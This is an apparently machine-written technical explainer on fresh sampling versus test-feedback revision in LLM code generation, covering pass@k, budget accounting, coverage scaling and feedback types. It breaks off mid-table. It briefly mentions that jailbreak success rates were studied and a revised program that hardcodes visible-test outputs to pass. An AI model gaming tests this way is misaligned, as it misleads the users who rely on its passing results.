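# Repeated sampling and test-driven revision in LLM code generation

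## Two ways to spend extra attempts, and how to compare them

Large language models can write programs from plain-language descriptions, but the first program is often wrong. Running it against a set of tests usually reveals the mistake within seconds, and a developer or an automated system can then ask the model for another program.

There are two ways to ask. The system can send the original description again, with no mention of the earlier attempt, and get a *fresh sample*. Or it can send the description along with the failed program, usually with the test results too, and ask for a corrected version, a *revision*. (Papers have many names for these. A fresh sample also goes by blind resampling or i.i.d. sampling, and revision by self-repair, refinement or multi-turn generation.)

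Every extra program costs money and takes time, so the two strategies draw on the same budget. Whether showing the model its mistake helps more than asking it again without feedback depends on the model, the tests and, to a surprising degree, how the experimenter counts the budget.

### One task, both strategies

A small task from HumanEval illustrates the difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 164 hand-written Python problems together with OpenAI's early code model Codex. The function receives a list of integers and must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, counting from zero. The description includes three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] gives 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0. The largest Codex model got this function right on 17% of its tries. The survey *From Code Foundation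 Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports best success rates above 95% on HumanEval. A current model would rarely need a second try on this task, but it is short enough to follow by hand.

The three examples can serve as *visible tests*, which the system may run any number of times. The final program is then judged on *hidden tests*, which neither the model nor the system around it can access beforehand. This split comes from programming contests, where the problem statement shows an example or two and the judges keep the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested DeepMind's contest-programming system on problems with an average of 1.7 example tests, 9.4 hidden tests and 193 additional tests that the team generated.

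Suppose the system asks for five fresh samples and gets the programs below. The tests are real and the programs are invented.

| Program | [5, 8, 7, 1], expected 12 | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], expected 9 | [30, 13, 24, 321], expected 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sums the even positions, forgets "odd" | 12 | 9 | 54 |
| B: sums the odd numbers, forgets "even positions" | 13 | 15 | 334 |
| C: right rule, but misses negative odd numbers | 12 | 9 | 0 |
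| D: counts positions from one | 1 | 6 | 334 |
| E: right rule | 12 | 9 | 0 |

The system throws out A, B and D. C and E both pass. C checks for oddness with a remainder function that returns −1 for a negative odd number, so it returns 0 on [−3, 2], where the answer is −3, and would fail a hidden test that included a negative odd number. E is correct, but the system has no way to distinguish it from C, so a random pick between them is right half the time. *Coverage* is the share of tasks for which at least one generated program is correct, and *selection* is the choice of which program to submit.

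The same five-program budget can go to revision instead. The model writes A. The system runs the visible tests and builds a new prompt from the description, program A and a message saying that on input [30, 13, 24, 321] the function returned 54 when the right answer is 0. The model's first revision is A with the variables renamed, a common result that researchers call *anchoring*. The second revision adds the check for odd numbers but loses the check on positions, which gives B. The third restores the position check but counts from one, which gives D. The fourth is E, which passes, and the system submits it. By then the prompt holds the description, four failed programs and four test reports. Keeping the full history is usual. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trains models to use test results, also keeps every earlier program and its feedback in the conversation.

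### Why five samples differ at all

All five fresh samples start from the same prompt, so they differ only if there is some randomness in how the model generates text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, which it uses to pick the token. *Temperature* is a number that divides the scores before that conversion. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher one it picks unlikely tokens more often. In the limit of zero it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and sampling again from the same prompt only produces the same program.

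Greedy decoding can ruin a comparison of fresh sampling and revision without anyone noticing. While preparing such a comparison for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that greedy decoding produced byte-identical retries, so fresh sampling would have had no effect. The experiment therefore drew every retry at temperature 0.8 in all conditions and used greedy decoding only for the first program, which all conditions share. Revision doesn't depend on randomness in the same way, because its prompt changes after each failure, so running an experiment at temperature zero handicaps fresh samples in particular.

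The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best with a single sample and 0.8 with a hundred. Only one sample in a large batch has to be correct, so variety helps. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency, though their solve rate was nearly the same across a wide range of temperatures. They also made AlphaCode's samples more varied by generating half in Python and half in C++ and by putting random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts.

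### Three uses of a test result

A system can use test results to stop once a program passes, to select among candidates by discarding those that fail, and to steer the next attempt by including the results in the prompt. Only steering is specific to revision. Repeated sampling also needs tests to decide sensibly when to stop and which program to submit. AlphaCode is the extreme case, since it discarded about 99% of its samples by running the example tests and never gave the model any of the results.

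So both strategies usually run tests. Repeated sampling uses the results only as a pass/fail filter, while revision reports them to the model. In the worked example, both strategies ran the same three tests on every program. With revision, the model also received the 54, with the drawback that it saw program A too.

The design of Gehring and colleagues shows the three uses in one loop. Visible tests produce the message, end the conversation when they all pass, and fix which program counts as final. Hidden tests then decide whether that program is correct. They keep the two sets apart partly because a model that reads expected outputs can copy them. A revision of A that returned 0 whenever the list starts with 30 would pass all three visible tests and be worthless. (The other reason is speed, as a full test suite can take long to run.)

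All of this assumes that a wrong program fails a visible test. If it passes them all, both strategies stop and submit it. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, found that 212 of 488 wrong programs passed every test the user could see.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the design of the revision loop. Many early reports that revision works compared it with a single attempt. Verma tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model against both baselines and found that revision with test output beat a single attempt by 12.2 percentage points but lost to an equal number of fresh samples by 6.1. Any kind of retry helps, so comparing revision only with a single attempt confuses the benefit of retrying with the benefit of feedback.

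### Three ways to score a strategy

The oldest common score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k programs is correct, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. If each independent sample for a task is correct with probability p, the task's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Codex solves the odd-numbers task 17% of the time, so its pass@5 on that task is about 61%.

Nobody knows p, of course. The naive approach is to generate k programs per task and look whether one passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore generated more programs than they needed (n = 200, for k up to 100), counted the number c that were correct, and computed

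pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. Take n = 10 programs, of which c = 2 are correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, and 56 of them miss both correct programs, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

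Plugging the observed pass rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. For 2 passes out of 10, this method gives 0.67. To see the bias in a small case, suppose p is exactly one half and k = 2, so the true answer is 0.75, and the experimenter generates just two programs. Both fail a quarter of the time, one passes half the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. Direct substitution gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in those cases, for an average of 0.625. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0, 1 and 1, for the correct average of 0.75.

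pass@k has a blind spot, which programs C and E already exposed. It counts a task as solved if a correct program exists somewhere in the pile, as if an oracle picked it out. With a hundred samples per problem, a version of Codex covered 77.5% of HumanEval. When Chen and colleagues had to choose one sample without running the tests, and took the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%.

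Li and colleagues introduced *n@k* to close this gap. The system generates k programs but may submit only n of them to the hidden tests, and it must choose those n using only information a contestant would have. The limit on n imitates the penalty for wrong submissions in a contest and stops a system from scoring well by submitting thousands of programs. Stating k makes comparisons fairer, because the solve rate rises with the number of samples. When n equals k, the score is pass@k. For the five programs above, pass@5 is 1, while 1@5 is one half if the submission is picked at random from the programs that pass the visible tests.

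n@k also repairs an unfairness that appears once revision enters. If an experimenter treats one whole conversation as one "sample", a conversation with five programs in it counts the same as a single program, and revision looks far better than it is. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, plotted both scores for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, on contest problems. Their pass@10, over ten conversations, kept rising as they allowed more turns. With 10@100, where every program in every conversation counts towards the hundred, the best setting was three turns. Longer conversations used up programs that would have been better spent on starting over. Gehring and colleagues count the same way, so that their 1@3 is one rollout (a complete run of the model on the task) with at most three programs.

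Counting programs ignores their length and any text that comes with them. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had the model explain the bug before each revision, which also uses tokens. They therefore proposed *pass@t*, the pass rate a strategy reaches set against the average number of tokens it generates. An experimenter fixes k in advance but has to run the strategy to measure t, and then compares its pass rate with that of fresh sampling at the same t. In the 2023 paper's data, the broad pattern was the same whether programs or tokens were counted, but in other studies the choice has changed the result.

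### What counts as the same budget

Many papers use the phrase "matched budget", but it doesn't have one meaning. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (Iscan, 2026) defines a matched output budget as the same number of generations for feedback and for sampling, though most readers would probably take it to mean the same number of tokens. Verma's conditions also match in attempts, but their token counts differ by a factor of more than five in the widest case.

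The number of programs can also differ from the number of model calls. Olausson and colleagues sometimes use one model to explain the bug and another to fix it, so each revised program takes two calls. Zheng and colleagues sometimes have the model plan in words before it writes code, but they don't count the planning as a turn, arguing that one longer call could do the same work.

Counting output tokens instead of attempts changes the comparison most when a revision is a small edit. In Jha's experiment the model either wrote a whole new program, which took 371.1 tokens on average, or replaced only the lines that a failing test pointed to, which took 21.7. Per attempt, fresh programs did better, with 10.1% correct against 4.4%. Below 372 tokens, however, the edits lead because there isn't room for a fresh program. Sixteen edits fit within that limit and solve 6.8% of the tasks. The first fresh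 program then solves 10.1%, and the edits never catch up. Jha calls attempts the wrong unit of cost, which seems right, but counting only output tokens favors edits, because it leaves out the prompt, and the prompt for an edit contains the whole program.

Revision uses more input tokens with each turn because every new turn resends the whole conversation. Caching reduces the cost. If a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, providers reuse the stored computation and charge less for that part. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) write the cost of a run as U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of a cached and an output token relative to a fresh input token. In the price lists they cite, c is between 0.025 and 0.1 and p is between 5 and 6.

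Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so c is 0.025 and p is 5. For the small task, let the description take 500 tokens, each program 400 and each test report 100. Five fresh samples use 2,500 input tokens. One program with four revisions uses 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 input tokens over its five calls, or 7,500 in total. The table treats every repeated opening as read from the cache and leaves out any other fees.

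| | Five fresh samples | One program, four revisions | Extra cost of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.100 | $0.140 | 40% |
| Caching | $0.084 | $0.101 | 20% |
| Caching, and 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens per program | $0.684 | $0.701 | 2% |

The last row needs some explanation. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI bills these reasoning tokens as output but doesn't show them to customers through its API (*Reasoning models* guide for developers). Other large providers do much the same, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which shows a sample call with 2,624 reasoning tokens and a 326-token answer. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found in *The Reasoning Tax* that this hidden reasoning often dominates the cost of a run. The longer prompt of a revision adds little by comparison.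 The cost of revising depends more on whether the model reasons for longer or shorter when it is given a failed program, and counting only the tokens in the visible program leaves this out. In the OpenAI guide's example conversation, earlier prompts and answers are kept but earlier reasoning is dropped, so the customer pays for new reasoning with each revision.

On long tasks, input accounts for most of the cost, because an agent working through a large codebase for dozens of turns reads far more than it writes. Yang and colleagues priced 8,058 recorded sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Output made up 11% of the cost and cached input 61%, so the cache price alone can reverse a ranking. Deleting old tool outputs from the conversation, a common way to keep prompts short, saved 19 to 36% with no cache discount but raised costs by 38 to 116% when cached tokens were priced at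 a tenth of the full rate. A cache only covers the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so deleting something early in the conversation means paying full price again for everything after it.

A comparison also depends on whether each method stops at its first success. If the visible tests catch every wrong program, a system that draws fresh samples until one passes, up to a maximum of five, would need 3.6 programs on average for the odd-numbers task at Codex's 17% success rate. A paper that reports a budget of five then overstates the number of programs generated. Gehring and colleagues note that their own runs may leave part of the nominal budget unused for this reason, and Verma attributes the low token count of fresh sampling partly to its earlier exits. Olausson and colleagues computed pass@t both with whole batches and with stopping at the first success, and revision looked somewhat worse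 with stopping.

The comparison also depends on how long the user is willing to wait. Fresh samples are independent, so a system can generate them all at once, which let Li and colleagues scale to millions of samples per problem. Each revision has to wait for the previous program and its test run. If each program takes a minute to write and test, five fresh samples generated at once take one minute, while a first program and four revisions take five. But a system that generates five samples at once uses the computation for all five even if the first would have been enough. Few studies measure waiting time or wasted samples. Jha says the right way to settle the question is to compare the two methods with capped tokens and matched waiting time, but did not run that comparison.

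## Repeated sampling: how success grows with the number of attempts

If each sample solves a task with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because every extra sample multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 1 − p. At Codex's 17% success rate on the odd-numbers function, sixteen samples would give about a 95% chance of at least one correct program. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p samples, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

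Coverage of a whole benchmark grows far more slowly. Tasks differ in p, and the first few samples solve the easy ones. The remaining tasks mostly have a small p, so the unsolved set gets harder with each further sample.

### Averaging over easy and hard tasks

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies between tasks. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). A small a puts many tasks close to zero. To get the average failure rate after k samples, multiply this density by (1−p)^k and integrate over p. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1−p), so the integral has a closed form:

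expected failure rate after k samples = Γ(a+b) Γ(b+k) / (Γ(b) Γ(a+b+k))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large k, Γ(b+k)/Γ(a+b+k) is close to k^(−a), so the average failure rate falls as a power of k, even though the rate on each task falls exponentially.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the average p is one third. The table compares this benchmark with one where p is exactly one third for every task.

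| Samples per task | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage if p is 1/3 on every task | 33% | 80% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Coverage if p varies as Beta(0.5, 1) | 33% | 59% | 78% | 89% |

The two benchmarks have the same success rate with one sample per task. When p varies, the failure rate falls from 67% with one sample to 41% with 4, 22% with 16 and 11% with 64. Quadrupling the samples roughly halves the remaining failures (4^(−0.5) = 1/2), so raising the success rate from 89% to about 94.5% would take 256 samples per task.

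A rough estimate gives nearly the same answer without the integral. After k samples, the model has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k and probably has not solved those whose p is well below it. With these parameters, the share of tasks with p below x is √x, so about √(1/64), or 12.5%, of the tasks should remain unsolved after 64 samples. The exact figure is 11%.

The formula also implies that after j failures on a task, the next fresh sample solves it with probability a/(a+b+j). In the example, that probability is 33% at the start, 9% after four failures, 3% after sixteen and under 1% after 64. It falls because the failures are evidence that the task is one of the hard ones, not because the model has gotten worse at it. After several failures, a system deciding whether to revise should compare revision's success rate with this lower figure, not with the success rate of a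 first attempt.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage curves by drawing 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. The problems were programming-contest problems from the CodeContests dataset and three sets of mathematics problems. They also tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, where each sample was a complete agent rollout and cost limited them to 250 samples per issue.

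Coverage rose for almost every model Brown and colleagues tried. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one rollout to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Current models score far higher, and the lasting result is the shape of the curves. Most of them fit log c ≈ a·k^b, where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and the fitted constants a and b are both negative. Models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, shifted sideways on a logarithmic axis, so a weaker model needs a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage.

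These are coverage figures, so they don't measure how well the correct sample can be picked out (see "Tests that miss bugs, and choosing among candidates"). The benchmarks' tests were also imperfect. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the test suite sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same program, although removing those issues changed the results little. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. With thousands of samples, some of the gain on such problems comes from samples that happen to produce the particular output the tests require.

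### Where the power law comes from

The fitted curves were puzzling because independent attempts should make the failure rate fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the failure rate did fall exponentially on each individual problem, and that only the average over problems followed a power law. The data were mathematics problems and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules), with no code.

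They then proved a more general version of the beta calculation. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows k^(−b) for large k if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). They state the law for the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare. The exponent depends only on the distribution of p near zero, so the share of easy tasks in a benchmark doesn't affect it.

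Jailbreaking Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception that supports the explanation. Attempts succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no cluster of prompts had a near-zero chance of success, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

### Predicting coverage from a few samples

Since the hard tasks set the slope, a small experiment can mislead. The usual way to predict pass@k at large k is to measure it at small k, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this fails. The points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. The curve may also not have reached its final slope at small k. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

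They instead model the distribution of p directly. For each problem they record the number of successes and attempts, find the a and b that make those counts most likely, and put these values into the failure formula. They sample next from the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Samples from easy problems add almost no information about pass@1000, so this rule directs more of the sampling to hard problems. Its benefit was clear on synthetic data but hard to isolate on the real sets. They compared predictions for k up to 1,000 with the results of 10,000 samples per problem on CodeContests and on mathematics and jailbreak data, and their method came closest throughout.

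The method assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p. That excludes revision, where the chance of success changes with what the prompt contains. The method also assumes that p is never exactly zero, so the fitted curve always reaches 100% eventually. On real benchmarks, p may be zero for some problems. Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models on CodeContests, all trained on less code than the other models they tested, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 samples per problem. That many failures on a problem show only that p is probably below 0.03%, so it could be one in 5,000 or zero.

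### What keeps p near zero

A model may fail a task because it can't solve it, or because it starts in the wrong direction nearly every time. Suppose that in 98 of 100 samples, a model misreads "even positions" in the odd-numbers task by counting from one, and that it gets the other two right half the time. Then p is 1%, and 50 samples have only about a 40% chance of including a correct program. The formula still holds, but most of the samples repeat the same misreading, even if some programs use loops and others don't.

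Models return to the same few ideas. Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, collected contest problems for which people had written many correct solutions, then drew 50 programs per problem from each of 24 models. They estimated the number of distinct algorithms in each set with a score that runs from 1, when all the programs are the same, up to the size of the set. Human solutions scored 14.27. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, although the models had produced about twice as many programs as the humans. With equal numbers of programs, even the best of several methods for increasing variety reached only about 70% of the human score. The score depends on a small model trained to imitate other models' judgments of similarity, so its exact value should be treated with some caution, but the gap is large.

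Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found that a p near zero often reflects a model's tendency to repeat the same approaches more than an inability to solve the problem. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write five solutions to each problem in sequence, with each prompt containing the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then trained the model to produce each of the five from the problem description alone, without testing them or filtering for correctness. The trained model samples each solution independently, without seeing earlier ones, but its solutions vary more than before.

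Retraining raised pass@100 from 85.1% to 96.0% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and from 50.7% to 63.2% on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. Training on five independently written solutions had almost no effect or made results worse, so the gain came from asking for different solutions. Across three benchmarks, the original model failed to solve 600 problems in 200 attempts each. The retrained model solved 244 of those but failed on 37 that the original had solved. The gains also appeared on problems held out of training.

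Retraining lowered the success rate on the first try from 75.7% to 73.5% on HumanEval+ and from 35.7% to 29.3% on DS-1000, but the retrained model pulled ahead by the second or third sample. Different models may therefore suit a user who wants one program and a system that can generate a hundred.

### Making samples differ

Raising the temperature is easier than retraining. In *Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) drew 50 programs per task from a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model at a range of temperatures. Coverage peaked between 1.6 and 1.8 on two sets of short Python functions, and between 1.2 and 1.4 on the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench. Both ranges are well above the 0.8 that Chen and colleagues found best for a hundred samples. Hard problems probably favor a lower temperature because their solutions are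 longer, which leaves more places where an unlikely token can break the program.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point because it acts on one token at a time. At a temperature high enough to produce unusual but valid tokens, the model also produces tokens that break the program. In Fithian and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen model's pass@100 on HumanEval+ peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6 and dropped steeply near 3.0. The retrained model reached 96.0% at a temperature of 0.8, though with 164 problems the difference is within the margin of error. Even at the best temperature, the untrained model's correct programs were more alike in structure than the retrained model's.

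Another approach is to vary the ideas before writing any code. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) introduced PlanSearch, which asks the model for observations about the problem, then for further observations based on different subsets of the first ones. The model turns each combination of observations into a plain-language strategy. Two programs written from different strategies are less likely to misread the problem in the same way than two written from the same prompt.

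A system can also mix models, temperatures and programming languages. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, show why this can help using an example with two tasks and two configurations. Configuration 1 solves task A 10% of the time and task B 1% of the time, and configuration 2 does the reverse. Ten samples from either configuration alone give an average coverage of 37.3%. Five from each give 43.8%, because the first few samples from a suitable configuration add more coverage than the last few.

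Their algorithm, OSCA, learns how to divide the sampling budget among configurations. It draws 50 samples from every configuration on each training problem to estimate the success rates. It then starts from a random split and moves one sample at a time between configurations, keeping each move that raises the predicted coverage. On LiveCodeBench, the configurations combined three models (GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model), temperatures from 0 to 1.6, and Python or C++. The table gives coverage on 205 later problems.

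| Samples per problem | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Python, temperature 0.2 | 47.1% | 51.7% | 55.7% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| Best single configuration | 48.9% | 57.3% | 62.9% | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| Equal share for every configuration | 51.4% | 73.3% | 81.5% | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| OSCA's learned mix | 64.5% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 86.1% | 87.7% |

Eight samples spread evenly over the configurations beat 512 from the best single one. Learning the mix helps mostly at small budgets, where an equal split wastes samples on poor configurations. By 512 samples the equal split is slightly ahead. The table also leaves out the resources needed up front to learn the mix, and its budget counts every sample equally, whether the model is cheap or expensive.

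Jangra and Muresan found that pooling all 24 models gave less variety than prompting a single model well, but they measured variety by counting algorithms. Mixing models can still improve coverage, because two models can choose the same algorithm and make different mistakes in writing it.

### A small model many times, or a large one once

Models also differ in how much computation they need, so one program from a large model may take as much as many from a small one. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama needed about 10 times the arithmetic of the 7-billion one and 14 times the running time. If the large model solves a task 30% of the time, ten samples from the small model, which take about as much arithmetic as one from the large model, do as well when the small model's p is about 3.5%. Below that, the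 large model is more likely to solve the task for the same amount of arithmetic, however large that amount is.

On HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks, the 7B and 13B models beat the 34B and 70B models at every budget, by 5 to 15 points when the budget was small. On APPS, which includes competition problems, the 13B model was best at almost every budget, but the 7B model fell behind as the budget grew. Hassid and colleagues suggest this happened because the 7B model could not produce enough correct answers, as the break-even figure predicts for harder tasks.

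Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama 3. For the same amount of computation, the 8B model covered more of the mathematics problems than the 70B model, but on CodeContests the 70B model was almost always the better choice. They also found that on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

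Samples that take little compute to generate help only if there is a way to pick out a good one. When Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7B model's programs by the probability a language model assigned to them instead of using tests, the selected programs were worse than a single greedy program from a larger model on the same time budget.

### Sampling at scale in programming contests

Systems built for programming contests have used repeated sampling most heavily. In 2022 Li and colleagues reported that AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a contest website. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reported that AlphaCode generated around 100,000 programs per problem and its successor, AlphaCode 2, up to a million. AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of competitors. As models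 improved, the number of samples fell. OpenAI's o3 reached a gold-medal score on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for secondary-school students, with 1,000 programs per problem.

Samadi and colleagues then reached a gold-medal score on the IOI 2025 problems with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, split into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. Their system, GenCluster, generated 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, grouped those that behaved alike, and had the model compare the groups to decide what to submit. It scored 332 points with 50 programs per subtask and 447 with 5,000, just above the gold threshold of 438. Generating the programs took 7.3 billion tokens, and the comparisons took another 7.3 billion.

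In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran an NVIDIA system during IOI 2026 under the contestants' time and submission limits, though outside the official ranking. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. For each problem, it generated 200 programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, and submitted ten per round. The run used up to 760 GPUs.

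The team also deliberately accepted lower-quality programs to generate more of them. They reduced the model's numerical precision, which cut its average single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast.

Their tests on the 2025 problems show how much the submission limit lowers the score. The larger of their two general-purpose models averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 505 with 200 programs per problem, all of them scored. When the system had to choose ten of the 200 to submit, the average was 344. Four more rounds of 200 programs each raised it to 502. From the second round on, however, the prompt included earlier programs and their scores, so the gain may have come partly from feedback and partly from the 800 extra programs.

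## Revision from test feedback: what goes into the prompt and what each round gains

Revision is a loop, and most versions of it share the same steps. They differ in how many rounds they allow and in what the model learns about each failure. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, used one of the simplest versions:

1. The model receives the function's signature and description and writes a program.
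2. The system extracts the code from the reply. It strips out reasoning text and formatting marks, and adds the function's opening line if the model left it out.
3. The system runs the program on the tests, with a limit of 15 seconds per test.
4. If every test passes, the loop stops. Otherwise the system records the type of error and its message.
5. The system builds a new prompt from the original description, the latest program and the error message. The model writes a corrected function, and the loop returns to step 2.

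Arimbur allows one initial program and up to four revisions per task. Each revision prompt contains only the latest failed program, so the model can't see when it is returning to an idea from two rounds earlier. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead adds every earlier output and its feedback to the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) does the same for up to ten rounds.

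### What to tell the model

Program A from the first section summed the numbers in even positions but did not check whether they were odd. The table shows what different kinds of feedback would add to the prompt after that failure.

| Feedback | What the model receives, besides the description and program A |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The code is wrong. Please fix it." |
| Bare error | An assertion error from the third test, without any values |
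| Failing input | On [30, 13, 24, 321] the function returned 54, and the right answer is 0 |
| Explanation | The model's own line-by-line account of what A does |
| Reflection | The model's own note on what went wrong, such as "I ignored the word 'odd'" |
| Execution trace | The values the running total took: 30, then 54 |

Researchers worked out most of these forms of feedback in 2023. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several of them on models of that time. On MBPP, where the model could see one test and two stayed hidden, GPT-4 solved 72.8% of the tasks without revision. Telling it only that a program had failed raised this to 78.8%, and adding the test result raised it to 80.6%. Also asking for an explanation or a trace made no difference. The trace was the model's own guess at the program's intermediate steps, not a recording of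 them. Test results mattered much more when the task was to translate C++ into Python. Telling GPT-4 only that its program had failed raised its score from 77.3% to 80.9%, and adding test results raised it to 88.8%.

*Self-Debug* and *Self-Refine* also examine revision without tests. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged its own answers to mathematics problems to be fine 94% of the time, and self-written feedback raised its score by only 0.2 points. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points. So a large part of the benefit comes from learning that there is a mistake. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) built *Reflexion*, an agent that turns such a signal, either a pass/fail result or a score, into a written summary and adds it to the context of the next attempt. They reported gains of up to 11% on HumanEval.

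In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, giving five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same 572 faulty programs with different kinds of feedback. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of functions in real projects, and real GitHub issues that required changing one function. Each model had one chance to fix each program. The models repaired an average of 53.1% of the programs with only a "fix it" message and 57.9% with test results.

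Some feedback was worse than the bare message. Warnings from pylint, a tool that checks code without running it, lowered the average to 49.2%, and comments from GPT-4o-mini, acting as a reviewer, lowered it to 48.8%. The same reviewer raised it to 62.9% when it could see the correct solution, which a real system wouldn't have. The best result, 63.6%, came from a mixture that included these comments. Of the kinds of feedback a real system could have, only test results beat the bare message, by about 5 points.

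Most of the faulty programs were not the models' own mistakes. Dai and colleagues obtained many of them by altering correct programs or collecting GPT-4o-mini's failures, so their results may not carry over exactly to a model revising its own work.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the experiment on the first version of the benchmark. Test results again did better than the bare message, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 Java functions with logic errors. It fixed 43 with the bare message and 41 with test output, which is no real difference.

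A likely reason is that the Java tests only checked whether a condition was true, so a failure report would normally not include the value the function had returned. Without that value, the report shows little more than that the test failed. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini had also created the bugs, which may have made them easy for it to spot without help.

### Seven models, up to five programs each

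Arimbur ran the simple loop on seven models released in 2024 and 2025, using the 164 HumanEval tasks and 257 tasks from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The table gives the cumulative percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | HumanEval, first program | After 2 revisions | After 4 revisions | MBPP, first program | After 2 revisions | After 4 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
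| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
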